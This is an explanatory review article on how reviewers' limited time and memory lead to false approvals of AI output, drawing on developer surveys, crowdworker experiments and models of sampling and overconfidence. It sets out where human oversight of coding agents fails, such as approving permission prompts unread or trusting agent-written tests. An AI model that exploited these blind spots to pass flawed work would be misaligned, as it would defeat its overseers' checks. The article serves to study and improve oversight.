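# How limits of time and memory affect human review of AI outputs

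## What a reviewer does and what an approval is worth

In human review of AI output, a person accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The reviewer may be a programmer checking code, a doctor reading a scan that software has already marked, or a paid rater choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Organisations count on reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes, but reviewers have limited time for each item and can hold only a little of it in mind at once. The question is whether they judge from a few checks and a few remembered cases, and whether they end up overconfident in what they approve.

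### A code change on the screen

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add support for discount codes to an online shop. A coding agent is an AI system that plans a task, edits files and runs commands by itself. When the agent reports that it has finished, the developer sees a short summary, a notice that all tests passed, and a diff, which lists every line the agent added or removed. The diff contains 600 such lines across eleven files. The developer can merge the change into the shop's code, repair it, or send it back.

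Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report interviews with 17 experienced developers, twelve of whom work at the same large technology company as the researchers. One developer opens the diff, forms an overall impression, checks the key areas the agent has modified, and then turns to smaller things. Another reads and approves every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on somebody knowing exactly how the code works. A third, who builds prototypes, is content to let the agent "just run wild". Several skip some of the reading and instead take passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, or the agent's written plan as a faithful account of what it did. Neither inference is safe. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, for example, and sometimes the agent wrote them itself. Dhanorkar and colleagues nevertheless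 came to see such shortcuts as imperfect but necessary for getting a good-enough review done.

Volume is one reason for the shortcuts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code the agents write. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Agents also stop mid-task to ask permission for single actions, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was only slightly lower, at 61%, among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code.

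### Samples, remembered and checked

The reviewer of the discount code bases the decision on pieces of evidence, called *samples*. External samples come from checking parts of the output, such as reading a function from top to bottom, running a test, or working out one price by hand. Internal samples come from the reviewer's own mind. The reviewer may remember a change by the same agent that broke the shop last month, or imagine a customer who enters two codes at once. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described a sense of familiarity with what the agent gets wrong and what it gets right almost every time. That familiarity presumably comes from remembered cases.

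A function the reviewer has read is evidence about this change, while a remembered failure is evidence about the agent's earlier changes, which may not resemble this one. An imagined failure becomes evidence only when the reviewer follows it through the code and sees what would happen.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners what most often makes them decide that they have verified a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, "enough" to approve it. When an AI had written the change, 55% chose their own ability to reason through all the critical cases, and 24% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour. When a person had written it, 29% chose reasoning and 41% chose tests. Reasoning through the critical cases may be the more demanding standard, but it covers only the cases the reviewer thinks of. A critical case that does not come to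 mind goes unchecked, with no sign that it is missing.

### Two ways to be wrong

An output is wrong if it has a fault that someone could in principle establish, even if nobody can see it at the time of review. Accepting a wrong output is a *false approval*, and rejecting or overriding a right one is a *false rejection*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for signs of a problem and has to distinguish them from harmless cues. Two numbers then describe a reviewer's performance: the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, called the *detection rate*, and the share of right outputs the reviewer rejects or overrides. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. Becoming more suspicious raises both numbers. To catch more faults without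 rejecting more good work, the reviewer needs better evidence, and the framework lists short viewing time and limited attention among the obstacles to getting it.

Research often describes the same errors in terms of reliance. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the AI's output, while *trust* is an attitude or belief about the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, separates the two because a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. *Overreliance* means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, which in a review is a false approval. One suspected cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this bias leads people both to follow wrong advice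 (commission) and to miss problems that the machine did not flag (omission).

Reviewers' low trust in AI-written code does not guarantee few false approvals. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 65% of practitioners said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. If they could not verify a part in time but thought it was probably fine, 44% said they would block an AI's change until they had resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a human's. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants each reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected one proposed revision, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. The label had no statistically supported effect, but reviewers accepted incorrect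 revisions more often when the code was more complex. The experiment tested a single short revision, which is smaller than a whole pull request, so its results do not flatly contradict the survey's. But observed decisions should count for more than reported habits as evidence about false approvals.

### The arithmetic of an approval

To see how much an approval tells someone who relies on it, suppose an AI writes 1,000 code changes with an *error rate* (the share of outputs that are wrong before review) of 10%. The reviewer catches 40% of the wrong changes and rejects 5% of the good ones.

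| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Of the 915 approved changes, 855 (93.4%) are right, compared with 90% without review. The reviewer rejects 40 faulty changes and 45 good ones, so more than half of the rejections are mistakes.

Odds make it easier to see what drives the result. Before review, the odds that a change is right are 9 to 1. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the rate of false rejections, an approval multiplies those odds by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). In the example, the multiplier is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, so the odds rise to 14.25 to 1, or a probability of 93.4%, as before. When *d* and *f* are equal, the multiplier is 1, and an approval carries no information, just as if the reviewer had rejected changes at random.

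The multiplier depends on the reviewer, and the starting odds depend on the AI. If a reviewer checks an AI that errs 1% of the time, 99.4% of the approved work is correct. If the same reviewer checks an AI that errs 30% of the time, 78.7% is correct. The reviewer works just as hard in both cases and usually does not know how often the AI errs.

*Calibration* is the match between a reviewer's stated confidence and how often their judgment is right. In the original example, a reviewer who is 93% sure of each approval is well calibrated, even though they catch only 40 of the 100 wrong changes. A reviewer who feels 99% sure should expect about nine wrong changes among the 915 approved, but has let through 60. This is *overconfidence*, confidence higher than the accuracy achieved. To justify 99% confidence, the reviewer would have to catch 91 or 92 of the wrong changes.

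The 40% detection rate is an assumption, and one experiment measured a much lower rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked with the company's coding agent. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. (Known mistakes placed among real outputs like this are called *seeded errors*.) The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Using that rate instead of 40% in the worked example would leave approved work 90.8% correct, barely better than with no review.

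The figure does not carry over directly to the review of a diff. The testers had no project at stake, a permission prompt gets less thought than finished code, and Anthropic published the result in support of an automatic checker that replaces the prompts. In the company's usage data, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they do not review everything the same way. Still, most testers approved the dangerous commands even though the text was there for them to read.

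### Where false approvals end up

When a reviewer approves faulty AI work that is in use, the fault can affect whatever the work is used for. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, 32% of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. This group reported approving agent actions without close review more often than the other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

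In training, a false approval affects the AI itself. Companies ask human judges to rate or compare a model's outputs and then adjust the model toward what the judges prefer, so a judge who prefers a wrong answer makes similar wrong answers more likely. The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers this problem under the heading "systematic human error". UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention among the sources of such error, along with cognitive biases, flawed reasoning, moral blind spots and each judge's prior beliefs. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many judgments, but collecting more judgments does not correct a systematic error, where judges all tend to miss the same sort of fault.

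UK AISI assumes that the model knows more about the task than its judges do, and gives the example of judges who cannot tell whether a piece of code will run by reading it. It calls coping with this a "mechanism design problem", which means taking the judges' limits as given and looking for a procedure (who judges, with what help, and how to combine the verdicts) that still steers the model toward good outputs. One candidate is to give more weight to judgments that raters make with more confidence. That should work if confident raters are right more often, but it would backfire if the most confident raters were the ones who had checked least, so calibration matters here too. UK AISI uses "overconfidence" differently, to mean a rater's habit of ignoring help from an AI assistant.

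*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including two authors from the institute, makes the stronger claim that familiar biases already contaminate the feedback that trains commercial systems. These include anchoring (the pull of a number seen first) and settling for the first acceptable option. The claim rests on decades of research on human judgment in general. They acknowledge that researchers have rarely applied this work to the evaluation of open-ended text, so extending it to people who rate AI answers remains a reasonable inference.

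### A conjecture in three links

If reviewers do let through more than they think, limits of time and memory may be the reason. This explanation depends on three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

1. **Limits lead to few samples.** A reviewer who is short of time or attention checks fewer parts of the output and calls fewer cases to mind. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of how workers use AI, makes this plausible: on a tight enough budget careful verification is no longer feasible, and workers who verify unreliably may hand the task over unchecked. Yet a hurried reviewer can also refuse to approve, as many of the practitioners in the survey by Rahman and colleagues say they would. To test the link, an experimenter varies time or workload and counts the checks.

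2. **Few samples lead to overconfidence.** Suppose each wrong change has its fault in one of ten functions, and the reviewer reads four of the ten, picked at random, and would recognise the fault on sight. The detection rate is then 40%. Finding nothing amiss in those four functions is a reason to move from 90% sure to about 94% sure. The conjecture is that people move further, to 99% say, because they do not allow for the six functions they have not read. If they do allow for them, thin evidence produces modest confidence and the chain breaks here. A test varies the number of samples and compares confidence with accuracy.

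3. **Overconfidence leads to false approvals.** A reviewer who already feels sure stops looking and accepts. But people can approve wrong work without any illusion about it. Someone who knows that they are only 94% sure may still accept the change, because another hour of reading would cost more than the fault is likely to. The test here is whether, on the same evidence, reviewers who feel surer accept more wrong outputs.

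Singh and colleagues found that complex code, which puts a heavier mental load on the reviewer, increased the number of false approvals. An approval alone does not show whether the reviewer checked less, felt surer, or could not follow the code, so an experiment can link mental load to false approvals without testing what connects them.

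## How much checking is worth its cost

A reviewer who checks only a few things isn't necessarily careless. Each check takes time from other work, and sooner or later the likely benefit of another check is too small to justify that time. The first link of the conjecture, that limits lead to few samples, could therefore hold even for a diligent reviewer. Cognitive scientists have modelled this trade-off, mostly to explain how people choose between simple options, and their models also show when stopping early is a mistake.

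### Thinking as a cost

In the classical theory of rational choice, a person works out what each option would bring on average and takes the best one. The working out is free. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, put a price on it. They consider the mental procedures that a human brain can actually carry out, and look for the one that maximises

expected value of the resulting decision − expected cost of the thinking.

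Checking an AI output is worthwhile only if it does more good than spending the same time and attention elsewhere. A quick rule of thumb that is right 85% of the time can therefore be better than a slow method that is right 95% of the time, if reviewers use the time it saves to make enough other decisions.

To build a resource-rational model, a researcher states the problem the mind has to solve, assumes a set of mental operations and the resources each one uses, and derives the procedure that best balances accuracy against resource use. The researcher then compares the model's predictions with what people do. If they differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and starts again, or stops once the assumptions are realistic enough.

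Lieder and Griffiths suppose that someone facing a decision usually applies a rule that has worked before, rather than doing this calculation in their head, because evolution and learning have already done most of the searching. The rule should do well on average over the situations that shaped it, so one bad decision does not refute the account. The account also does not imply that people always stop too soon. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, for example, they gather more evidence before deciding than the optimal model calls for.

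The approach assumes that people have adapted to their task. Lieder and Griffiths expect it to have problems where they have not, such as when people are still getting used to a new environment, or in rare situations where performance has no serious consequences. Reviewing AI output is new to many reviewers, and a reviewer may never learn that an approved change failed. It is therefore safer to use the optimum as a benchmark for reviewers than to assume that they reach it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same theory to suggest that people may accept a language model's output without checking it when a task demands more thought than they can give. This is an inference from general limits on thinking, and it does not establish how much checking would have been worthwhile.

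### What a few samples buy

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how many mental samples a person should draw before choosing between two options. For example, a driver can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel. Taken together, everything the driver knows about the traffic implies that the bridge will be faster with probability *p* = 0.7. Nobody can go through all of that knowledge at a junction, so the driver imagines one possible state of the roads, or perhaps a few, and takes the route that is faster in most of them.

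Each imagined case favours the bridge with probability *p*. If the driver draws an odd number of cases, *k*, the chance that most of them favour the bridge is

*q* = Σ C(*k*, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, with *i* running from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*,

where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* cases out of *k*. For three cases this is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784.

Picking the better option does not guarantee being right, because the bridge is slower on 30% of days. The driver is right either by choosing the bridge on a day when it is faster or by choosing the tunnel on a day when that is faster:

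accuracy = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

With three samples, that gives 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 0.61. The last column of the table averages the accuracy over all values of *p* from 0.5 to 1, treating each as equally likely.

| Samples | Chance of picking the better option (*q*) | Accuracy at *p* = 0.7 | Average accuracy over all *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
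| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Full knowledge | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

On average, a single sample gives two thirds of the improvement over guessing that full knowledge would give. More samples help most when *p* is around 0.7. They help little near 0.5, where the two options are about equally likely to be right however long the driver thinks, or near 1, where the first sample almost always gives the answer.

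Vul and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that people do decide on so few samples. People guessed, for instance, how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. Their guesses varied about as much as real baking times do, as though each person had thought of one or a few cakes. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if each person knew only a few cakes. They think sampling is more likely, partly because two guesses by the same person resemble each other less when more time passes between them.

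Vul and colleagues also tested whether people sample more when more is at stake. They used experiments in which people repeatedly guess which of two options will pay off. Many people choose the better option about as often as it pays, instead of every time. If it pays 70% of the time, they are right 58% of the time, as if they had drawn one sample per choice. Across 25 such studies, the money at stake had a correlation of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81) with the number of samples that people's choices implied. People came closer to always choosing the better option when more money was at stake. However, the studies differed in many other ways, and the number of samples was calculated from people's choices because it can't be observed directly. The correlation is decent evidence that people adjust their effort in the right direction, but only weak evidence that they adjust it by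 the right amount.

### One sample or none

The best number of samples depends on how long each one takes compared with the rest of the decision, such as carrying it out and moving on to the next. Vul and colleagues call this the action/sample ratio. At a ratio of 5, the rest of the decision takes as long as five samples, so taking five samples doubles the total time.

Taking more samples before each decision can lower a person's total score, because the gain in accuracy may not make up for the decisions they no longer have time to make. Suppose acting takes 50 seconds and each sample takes 10. A right decision earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so the average score per decision is twice the accuracy minus one. With one sample per decision, a person makes 60 decisions an hour at an average of a third of a point each, for a total of 20 points. Three samples raise the average to 0.4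 but leave time for only 45 decisions, so the total falls to 18. With five samples, the total is about 15.

When acting takes longer, each sample adds proportionally less to the total time, so drawing more samples eventually becomes worthwhile. Under these assumptions, three samples become better than one when acting takes 9 times as long as drawing a sample. Vul and colleagues calculated the optimum at spaced intervals of this ratio and report that one sample is best below 10. They consider ratios near 10 plausible for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering one possibility may take a few tenths of a second, though they call this speculation.

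Guessing without a sample is never best here, because right and wrong guesses cancel out. If errors go unpunished, though, a guesser still averages half a point per decision and can make many more decisions. Vul and colleagues give the example of someone with 100 seconds who needs one second to act and one second to take a sample, and who earns a dollar for each right answer. Guessing every time earns about $50. Taking one sample each time leaves room for only 50 decisions, which would earn $33 at the average accuracy in the table and $50 at perfect accuracy. By the table's figures, a first sample is worth taking only when the ratio of action time to sample time exceeds 3 (Vul and colleagues put the threshold at 2).

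Vul and colleagues found that the optimal number of samples was nearly the same when, instead of fixing the number in advance, they modelled people who stop as soon as one option is far enough ahead. But these results assume that all errors are about equally serious. A few samples will usually miss a rare outcome, even a disastrous one. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, calculate that someone who imagined rounds of Russian roulette at their true odds would need to imagine 51 to be 99.99% sure of declining to play. For a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance, it would take almost 700,000 samples to have a 50% chance of thinking of it at all. They propose that people get round this by thinking of extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, which protects against disaster but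 makes such outcomes seem more common than they are.

### When another check pays

Applying this to review takes some care, because the driver only consults what they already know, while a reviewer who runs a test or reads a function learns something new. No amount of imagining can raise the driver's accuracy above 70%. Vul and colleagues note that internal sampling and gathering evidence from the world are closely related formally, and they expect similar trade-offs in both. The analysis below applies their reasoning to review, using invented numbers.

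Let *e* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that the check exposes the error if there is one, *L* the loss avoided by catching it, and *t* the cost of the check. The check pays if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *t*.

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and finds 40% of errors, each of which would take 100 minutes to fix later. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.40 × 100 = 4 minutes per output, so it is worth doing. At an error rate of 5%, it saves only 2 minutes, which is less time than it takes. The break-even error rate is 7.5%.

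Now suppose the error rate is 10% and the first check of an output finds nothing. Across 1,000 outputs, one check each would catch 40 of the 100 wrong ones, leaving 60 wrong among the other 960, or 6.25%. A second check that finds 40% of the remaining errors would save only 2.5 minutes per output, less than it takes, so the reviewer should check once and then approve, even though this lets the 60 wrong outputs through.

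A reviewer who minimises total cost stops checking an output once the remaining chance of an error drops below 7.5%, whatever the AI's initial error rate. If the AI errs 20% of the time, the reviewer makes up to three checks, after which about 5% of the approved outputs are wrong. If it errs 7% of the time, the reviewer makes no checks and all of its errors go through. The approved work from the worse AI therefore has a lower error rate, but the reviewer spends up to nine minutes on each output.

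False rejections also take time. If the check leads the reviewer to reject 5% of good outputs, and each rejection causes 20 minutes of needless rework, then at a 10% error rate the check adds an average of 0.9 minutes of rework per output. This cancels almost all of the one minute that the check seemed to save.

Rare but serious faults, however, can justify more checking. If a fault occurs in one output in a thousand but would take 20,000 minutes to deal with, such as code that deletes customer records, a check that finds 40% of such faults is worth up to 8 minutes per output. Someone who estimates the value of checking from a few typical changes will probably not see such a fault, and will conclude that the check is a waste of time.

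All of this assumes that the reviewer knows *e*, *d* and *L*. A reviewer who believes the AI errs 5% of the time, when it actually errs 10%, will skip a worthwhile check despite good intentions.

### When someone else bears the loss

Reviewers and organisations can also disagree about how much checking is worthwhile, even when both know how long it takes and how much loss it is likely to prevent. The organisation bears both the time spent and the loss from a missed fault, while the reviewer always spends the time but may bear only part of the loss, because the fault surfaces months later or affects another team.

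If the reviewer bears a quarter of each loss, an error that loses the organisation 100 minutes counts as only 25 for the reviewer, so the 3-minute check is worthwhile for the reviewer only when more than 30% of outputs are wrong. At error rates between 7.5% and 30%, checking benefits the organisation but not the reviewer. At 20%, skipping the check saves the reviewer 3 minutes per output but loses the organisation 8, a net loss of 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, over 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who bears none of the loss has no reason to check at any error rate, just as a guesser who faces no penalty for being wrong does best by taking no samples.

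This is one possible explanation for the differences among the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed. The one who reads every line probably has more to lose from a fault than the one who builds prototypes. Paid raters have the least incentive to check, since someone who earns a fixed sum per item loses income with each extra minute and rarely suffers the consequences of a wrong verdict. They may still want to do the job properly, as many people do, and that desire is part of *L* in the formula, along with money and blame.

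### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

If reviewers weigh the effort of checking in this way, they should approve more outputs when rejecting one takes more work, and approve more accurately when they are paid for accuracy. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States.

Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table stood a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant marked the value as correct or incorrect. In fact the researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so that they controlled which were wrong and how. They varied three things at random and independently of each other:

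- Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone received, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

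When participants had to type in a value to reject a suggestion, they accepted more of the wrong suggestions and rejected fewer of the right ones. A cost model predicts both changes, because typing adds work to every rejection, justified or not.

Yet overall accuracy rose slightly, from 66% without the requirement to 68% with it, although the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they spent. Participants saw four wrong suggestions and three right ones, so accuracy could rise only if the rate of false rejections fell by at least a third more than the rate of false approvals rose. Reluctance to type may therefore not be the only cause. Some participants who were about to reject a right suggestion presumably looked for the correct value and found that the AI had already given it. That would explain fewer false rejections but not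 more false approvals, so some reluctance must also have played a part. Beck and colleagues describe a weak tendency to avoid work.

The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to either kind of error. This seems to contradict the cost model, in which a larger reward for being right should lead to more checking, but Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. One participant in ten would win it, so its average value was 7.5 pence. Participants spent roughly nine minutes on the ten tables, and at the rate of pay this implies, 7.5 pence pays for about 20 seconds of work, or two seconds per table. Still, typing in a number also takes only seconds, and that was enough to change what people did. If a small effort at the moment of rejection counts for more than a small and uncertain reward later, simply weighing total effort against total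 reward leaves something out.

Beck and colleagues' other explanation is that participants were already trying hard and could not do better. The errors they missed support this. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented values and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Another minute with the table had a low *d* for such errors, and a bonus does not make a check worth doing if it is unlikely to find the error. Evidence on whether time helped is mixed. The time participants spent was unrelated to their accuracy in the raw data, but slower participants were more accurate once the researchers controlled for other differences.

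The evidence on expectations about the AI was mixed too. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. That fits the formula if they expected fewer errors, although people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways. Starting with three wrong suggestions should have raised the expected error rate for anyone who noticed, but it had no meaningful effect on how participants handled the next seven.

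### Can the cost model fail?

A cost model can explain why the bonus had no effect, but it could also have explained the opposite result. If the bonus had worked, the explanation would have been that the reward made more checking worthwhile. Since it did not, perhaps the reward was too small or the checks too ineffective. If we can freely choose how much effort a check takes, how often it finds an error and how much the reviewer minds being wrong, we can make almost any amount of checking look optimal.

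Bates, Sims and Jacobs make this objection in a more general form in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article. They observe that resource-rational models assume limited time in one area, limited memory in another and limited attention in a third, with no rule for what counts as a limit. They argue that this risks "just-so" theorising, in which the researcher picks whichever limit fits the data. They would rather explain behaviour in every area by a single limit, the amount of information the mind can store or transmit.

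Lieder and Griffiths answer that limits such as processing speed and memory capacity are real properties of the brain that researchers can measure separately from the behaviour they want to explain, so a model that relies on measured limits can be shown to be wrong. If researchers have to estimate a limit from the data, they should test the model's predictions on data it was not fitted to. Lieder and Griffiths also doubt that one kind of limit is enough, since running out of time differs from running out of memory. They concede that these limits are still difficult to measure, and that this makes resource-rational models hard to refute in practice.

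The reply is a sound rule of method, but it protects only models whose makers follow it. Beck and colleagues did not measure how much time and effort a check took or how much their participants cared about being right, so their experiment doesn't show whether the participants checked as much as was worthwhile. Review is easier to study than most of the mental processes that Lieder and Griffiths discuss, because much of the checking is visible. An experimenter can time each check, use seeded errors to measure how often it exposes a fault, and set how much money a reviewer loses for a false approval. Fixing these values leaves far less room to adjust the model afterwards. If reviewers who know them still skip a 3-minute check that would save them 8 minutes on average, the time it takes cannot be the reason.

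## How a few remembered cases become a feeling of confidence

A reviewer may skip a worthwhile check because they already feel sure of the output. According to the second link of the conjecture, that feeling comes from having few samples and failing to allow for how few they are. Small samples make judgments less accurate, but the error can be toward doubt as well as confidence, so they make people too sure only if another condition holds. Psychologists have built several models of how people turn a handful of recalled or imagined cases into a probability, and the models differ on the direction of the error.

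### Five outputs without an error

Suppose 5% of an AI's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer can recall five earlier outputs. If those five are a random sample, the chance that none of them was wrong is 0.95⁵, or 77%. About three in four such reviewers will therefore remember no errors.

A reviewer who takes that record at face value concludes that the AI never errs, since zero errors in five outputs is a rate of 0%. Another reviewer might start from a rough expectation, which statisticians call a *prior*, and use the five cases to adjust it. A uniform prior treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and five clean outputs bring the estimate down to 14%, almost three times the true rate. A reviewer with good reason to expect one error in twenty could use a prior centred on 5% and give it as much weight as twenty earlier outputs. The five clean outputs would then lower the estimate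 to 4%.

| Wrong outputs among the five | How often this happens | Estimate at face value | Estimate with a uniform prior | Estimate with a prior centred on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 0% | 14% | 4% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 29% | 8% |
| 2 | 2% | 40% | 43% | 12% |
| Average | | 5% | 18% | 5% |

Reviewers who take their five cases at face value make estimates that are right on average but spread out, because the sample is small. Most of them think the AI is better than it is, and a minority think it is far worse. Reviewers who start from a uniform prior are all too suspicious of the AI.

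These differences affect who checks. The 3-minute check described earlier was worth doing when more than 7.5% of outputs were wrong. If the AI errs 10% of the time, 59% of reviewers will remember five clean outputs, and those who estimate the error rate directly from that record will skip a worthwhile check. Reviewers with a uniform prior would all do the check, but they would also needlessly keep checking an AI that errs only 5% of the time.

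### The range of four cases

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) presents a naive sampling model, in which people accurately describe the cases they recall. Their only mistake is to assume that the whole population looks like those cases. The same three psychologists applied the idea more widely in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007).

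Suppose someone has to estimate the population of Burma without knowing it. In the model, they proceed in three steps:

1. They recall a fact about Burma, such as that it is in Asia, which tells them what kind of case to look for.
2. They call to mind a few other Asian countries whose populations they know.
3. They read the answer off those countries. Asked for a range that is certain to include Burma's population, they give the smallest and largest figures they have recalled.

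With four countries, that range is much too narrow. Burma is as likely as any of the four to be the smallest or the largest of the five. It has a 1/5 chance of each, so it falls inside the range of the other four only 60% of the time. The range of *n* cases covers (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the population on average, so three cases cover 50%, and it takes 19 to cover 90%.

Narrower ranges have the same problem. Someone who wants to be 50% sure might give the middle half of their sample. With four cases from a bell-shaped population, that range would contain 39% of the population if the sample were centred correctly, because small samples tend to be less spread out than the population. The sample is usually off-centre too, which lowers the figure to 34%. Someone who looks only at the sample can't see either problem, so they don't allow for them.

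People's intervals miss the true value far too often. In the studies that Hansson and colleagues cite, ranges that people called 100% certain often contained the true value only about 40% of the time. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports that 90% intervals contained it about 30 to 35% of the time. By the formula, a random sample would do that badly only if it had about two cases. Either people recall very few cases, or something besides sample size makes their intervals narrow.

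### Producing a range and judging one

The naive sampling model also predicts that people will judge a range more accurately when someone else produced it. Suppose one person uses the populations of four countries they remember to produce a range for Burma's population, and a second person has to say how likely the range is to contain the true figure. The second person recalls four countries of their own and counts how many fall inside the range. On average 60% will, so the second person will say about 60%, which is correct. The first person would check the range against the same four countries used to produce it, find all of them inside, and say 100%.

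Hansson and colleagues tested this with 40 undergraduates. Twenty of them produced ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 ranges at each of three levels of certainty (50%, 75% and 100%). Each of the other twenty saw the ranges from one person in the first group and judged the probability that each range contained the true population. The judges were much less overconfident than the producers. When the judges then produced their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two further experiments in which judging the same ranges almost eliminated the overconfidence.

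The judges' confidence still exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, though the simulations had predicted almost no gap. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have recalled some of the same countries. A judge who recalled exactly the countries the producer had used would lose the advantage of judging. This is plausible because some countries come to most people's minds first, but the experiment did not record which countries anyone thought of.

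Reviewing AI output is usually more like judging an answer than producing one, because the AI has already supplied the answer and the reviewer has to decide how likely it is to be right. The most extreme overconfidence in this literature appears when people produce answers themselves, which reviewers seldom do, and the evidence on judging answers suggests a smaller problem.

Even when reviewers do form a range from memory, a narrow range may lead them to reject correct outputs rather than approve faulty ones. If a reviewer checks an AI's cost estimates against the range of four similar projects, about 40% of correct estimates would fall outside that range, and the reviewer would be tempted to reject them. Narrow ranges would lead to false approvals if they made reviewers underestimate how bad a fault could be. Someone who remembers four faults, the worst of which took 90 minutes to repair,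 may treat 90 minutes as the limit and skip a worthwhile check, although the next fault has a one-in-five chance of being worse than all four.

### Do people go by a few recalled cases?

If short-term memory limits how many cases people can consider at once, people with more short-term memory should produce wider ranges. *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals*, a thesis that brings together four studies, reports support for this prediction. Such a limit would also mean that years of experience would not cure a reviewer's overconfidence, because an experienced reviewer has more cases to choose from but can still hold only a few in mind.

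*Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation* (Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler, 2016) tested the prediction on general knowledge questions, without controlling what participants already knew. For each of 20 questions, 49 people gave a range they were meant to be 80% sure contained the right answer, but only about 30% of the ranges did. The number of digits each person could repeat back, a measure of short-term memory, did not significantly predict how wide their ranges were and had almost no relation to how overconfident they were.

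The result is weaker evidence against the model than it first appears. The correlation between memory and width was 0.27, just short of statistical significance with so few people. Kaesler and colleagues describe the trend as opposite to the prediction, but they gave wider ranges lower scores, and by that scoring people with better memories gave somewhat wider ranges. The near-zero relation between memory and overconfidence is harder to reconcile with the model.

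Kaesler and colleagues favour the explanation that people give narrow ranges because they want to be useful, not because of how memory works. A range of 1 to 500 million is almost certain to be right but useless to the listener. In earlier experiments they describe, people receiving estimates preferred a narrow range that missed the truth to a very wide one that contained it. In Kaesler and colleagues' own data, people who disliked leaving questions open gave narrower ranges. If this account is right, part of what looks like overconfidence is a choice about how to communicate, and that choice would not necessarily affect whether a reviewer feels sure enough to approve something.

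People might judge from a few recalled cases, or they might keep a running impression of everything they have seen. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) compared these possibilities in four experiments, and a model in which people retrieve a small sample when asked predicted the data better. Some participants even guessed values that they identified as the least likely when asked directly. Averaging a few recalled cases can produce such a value if some cases are high and others low.

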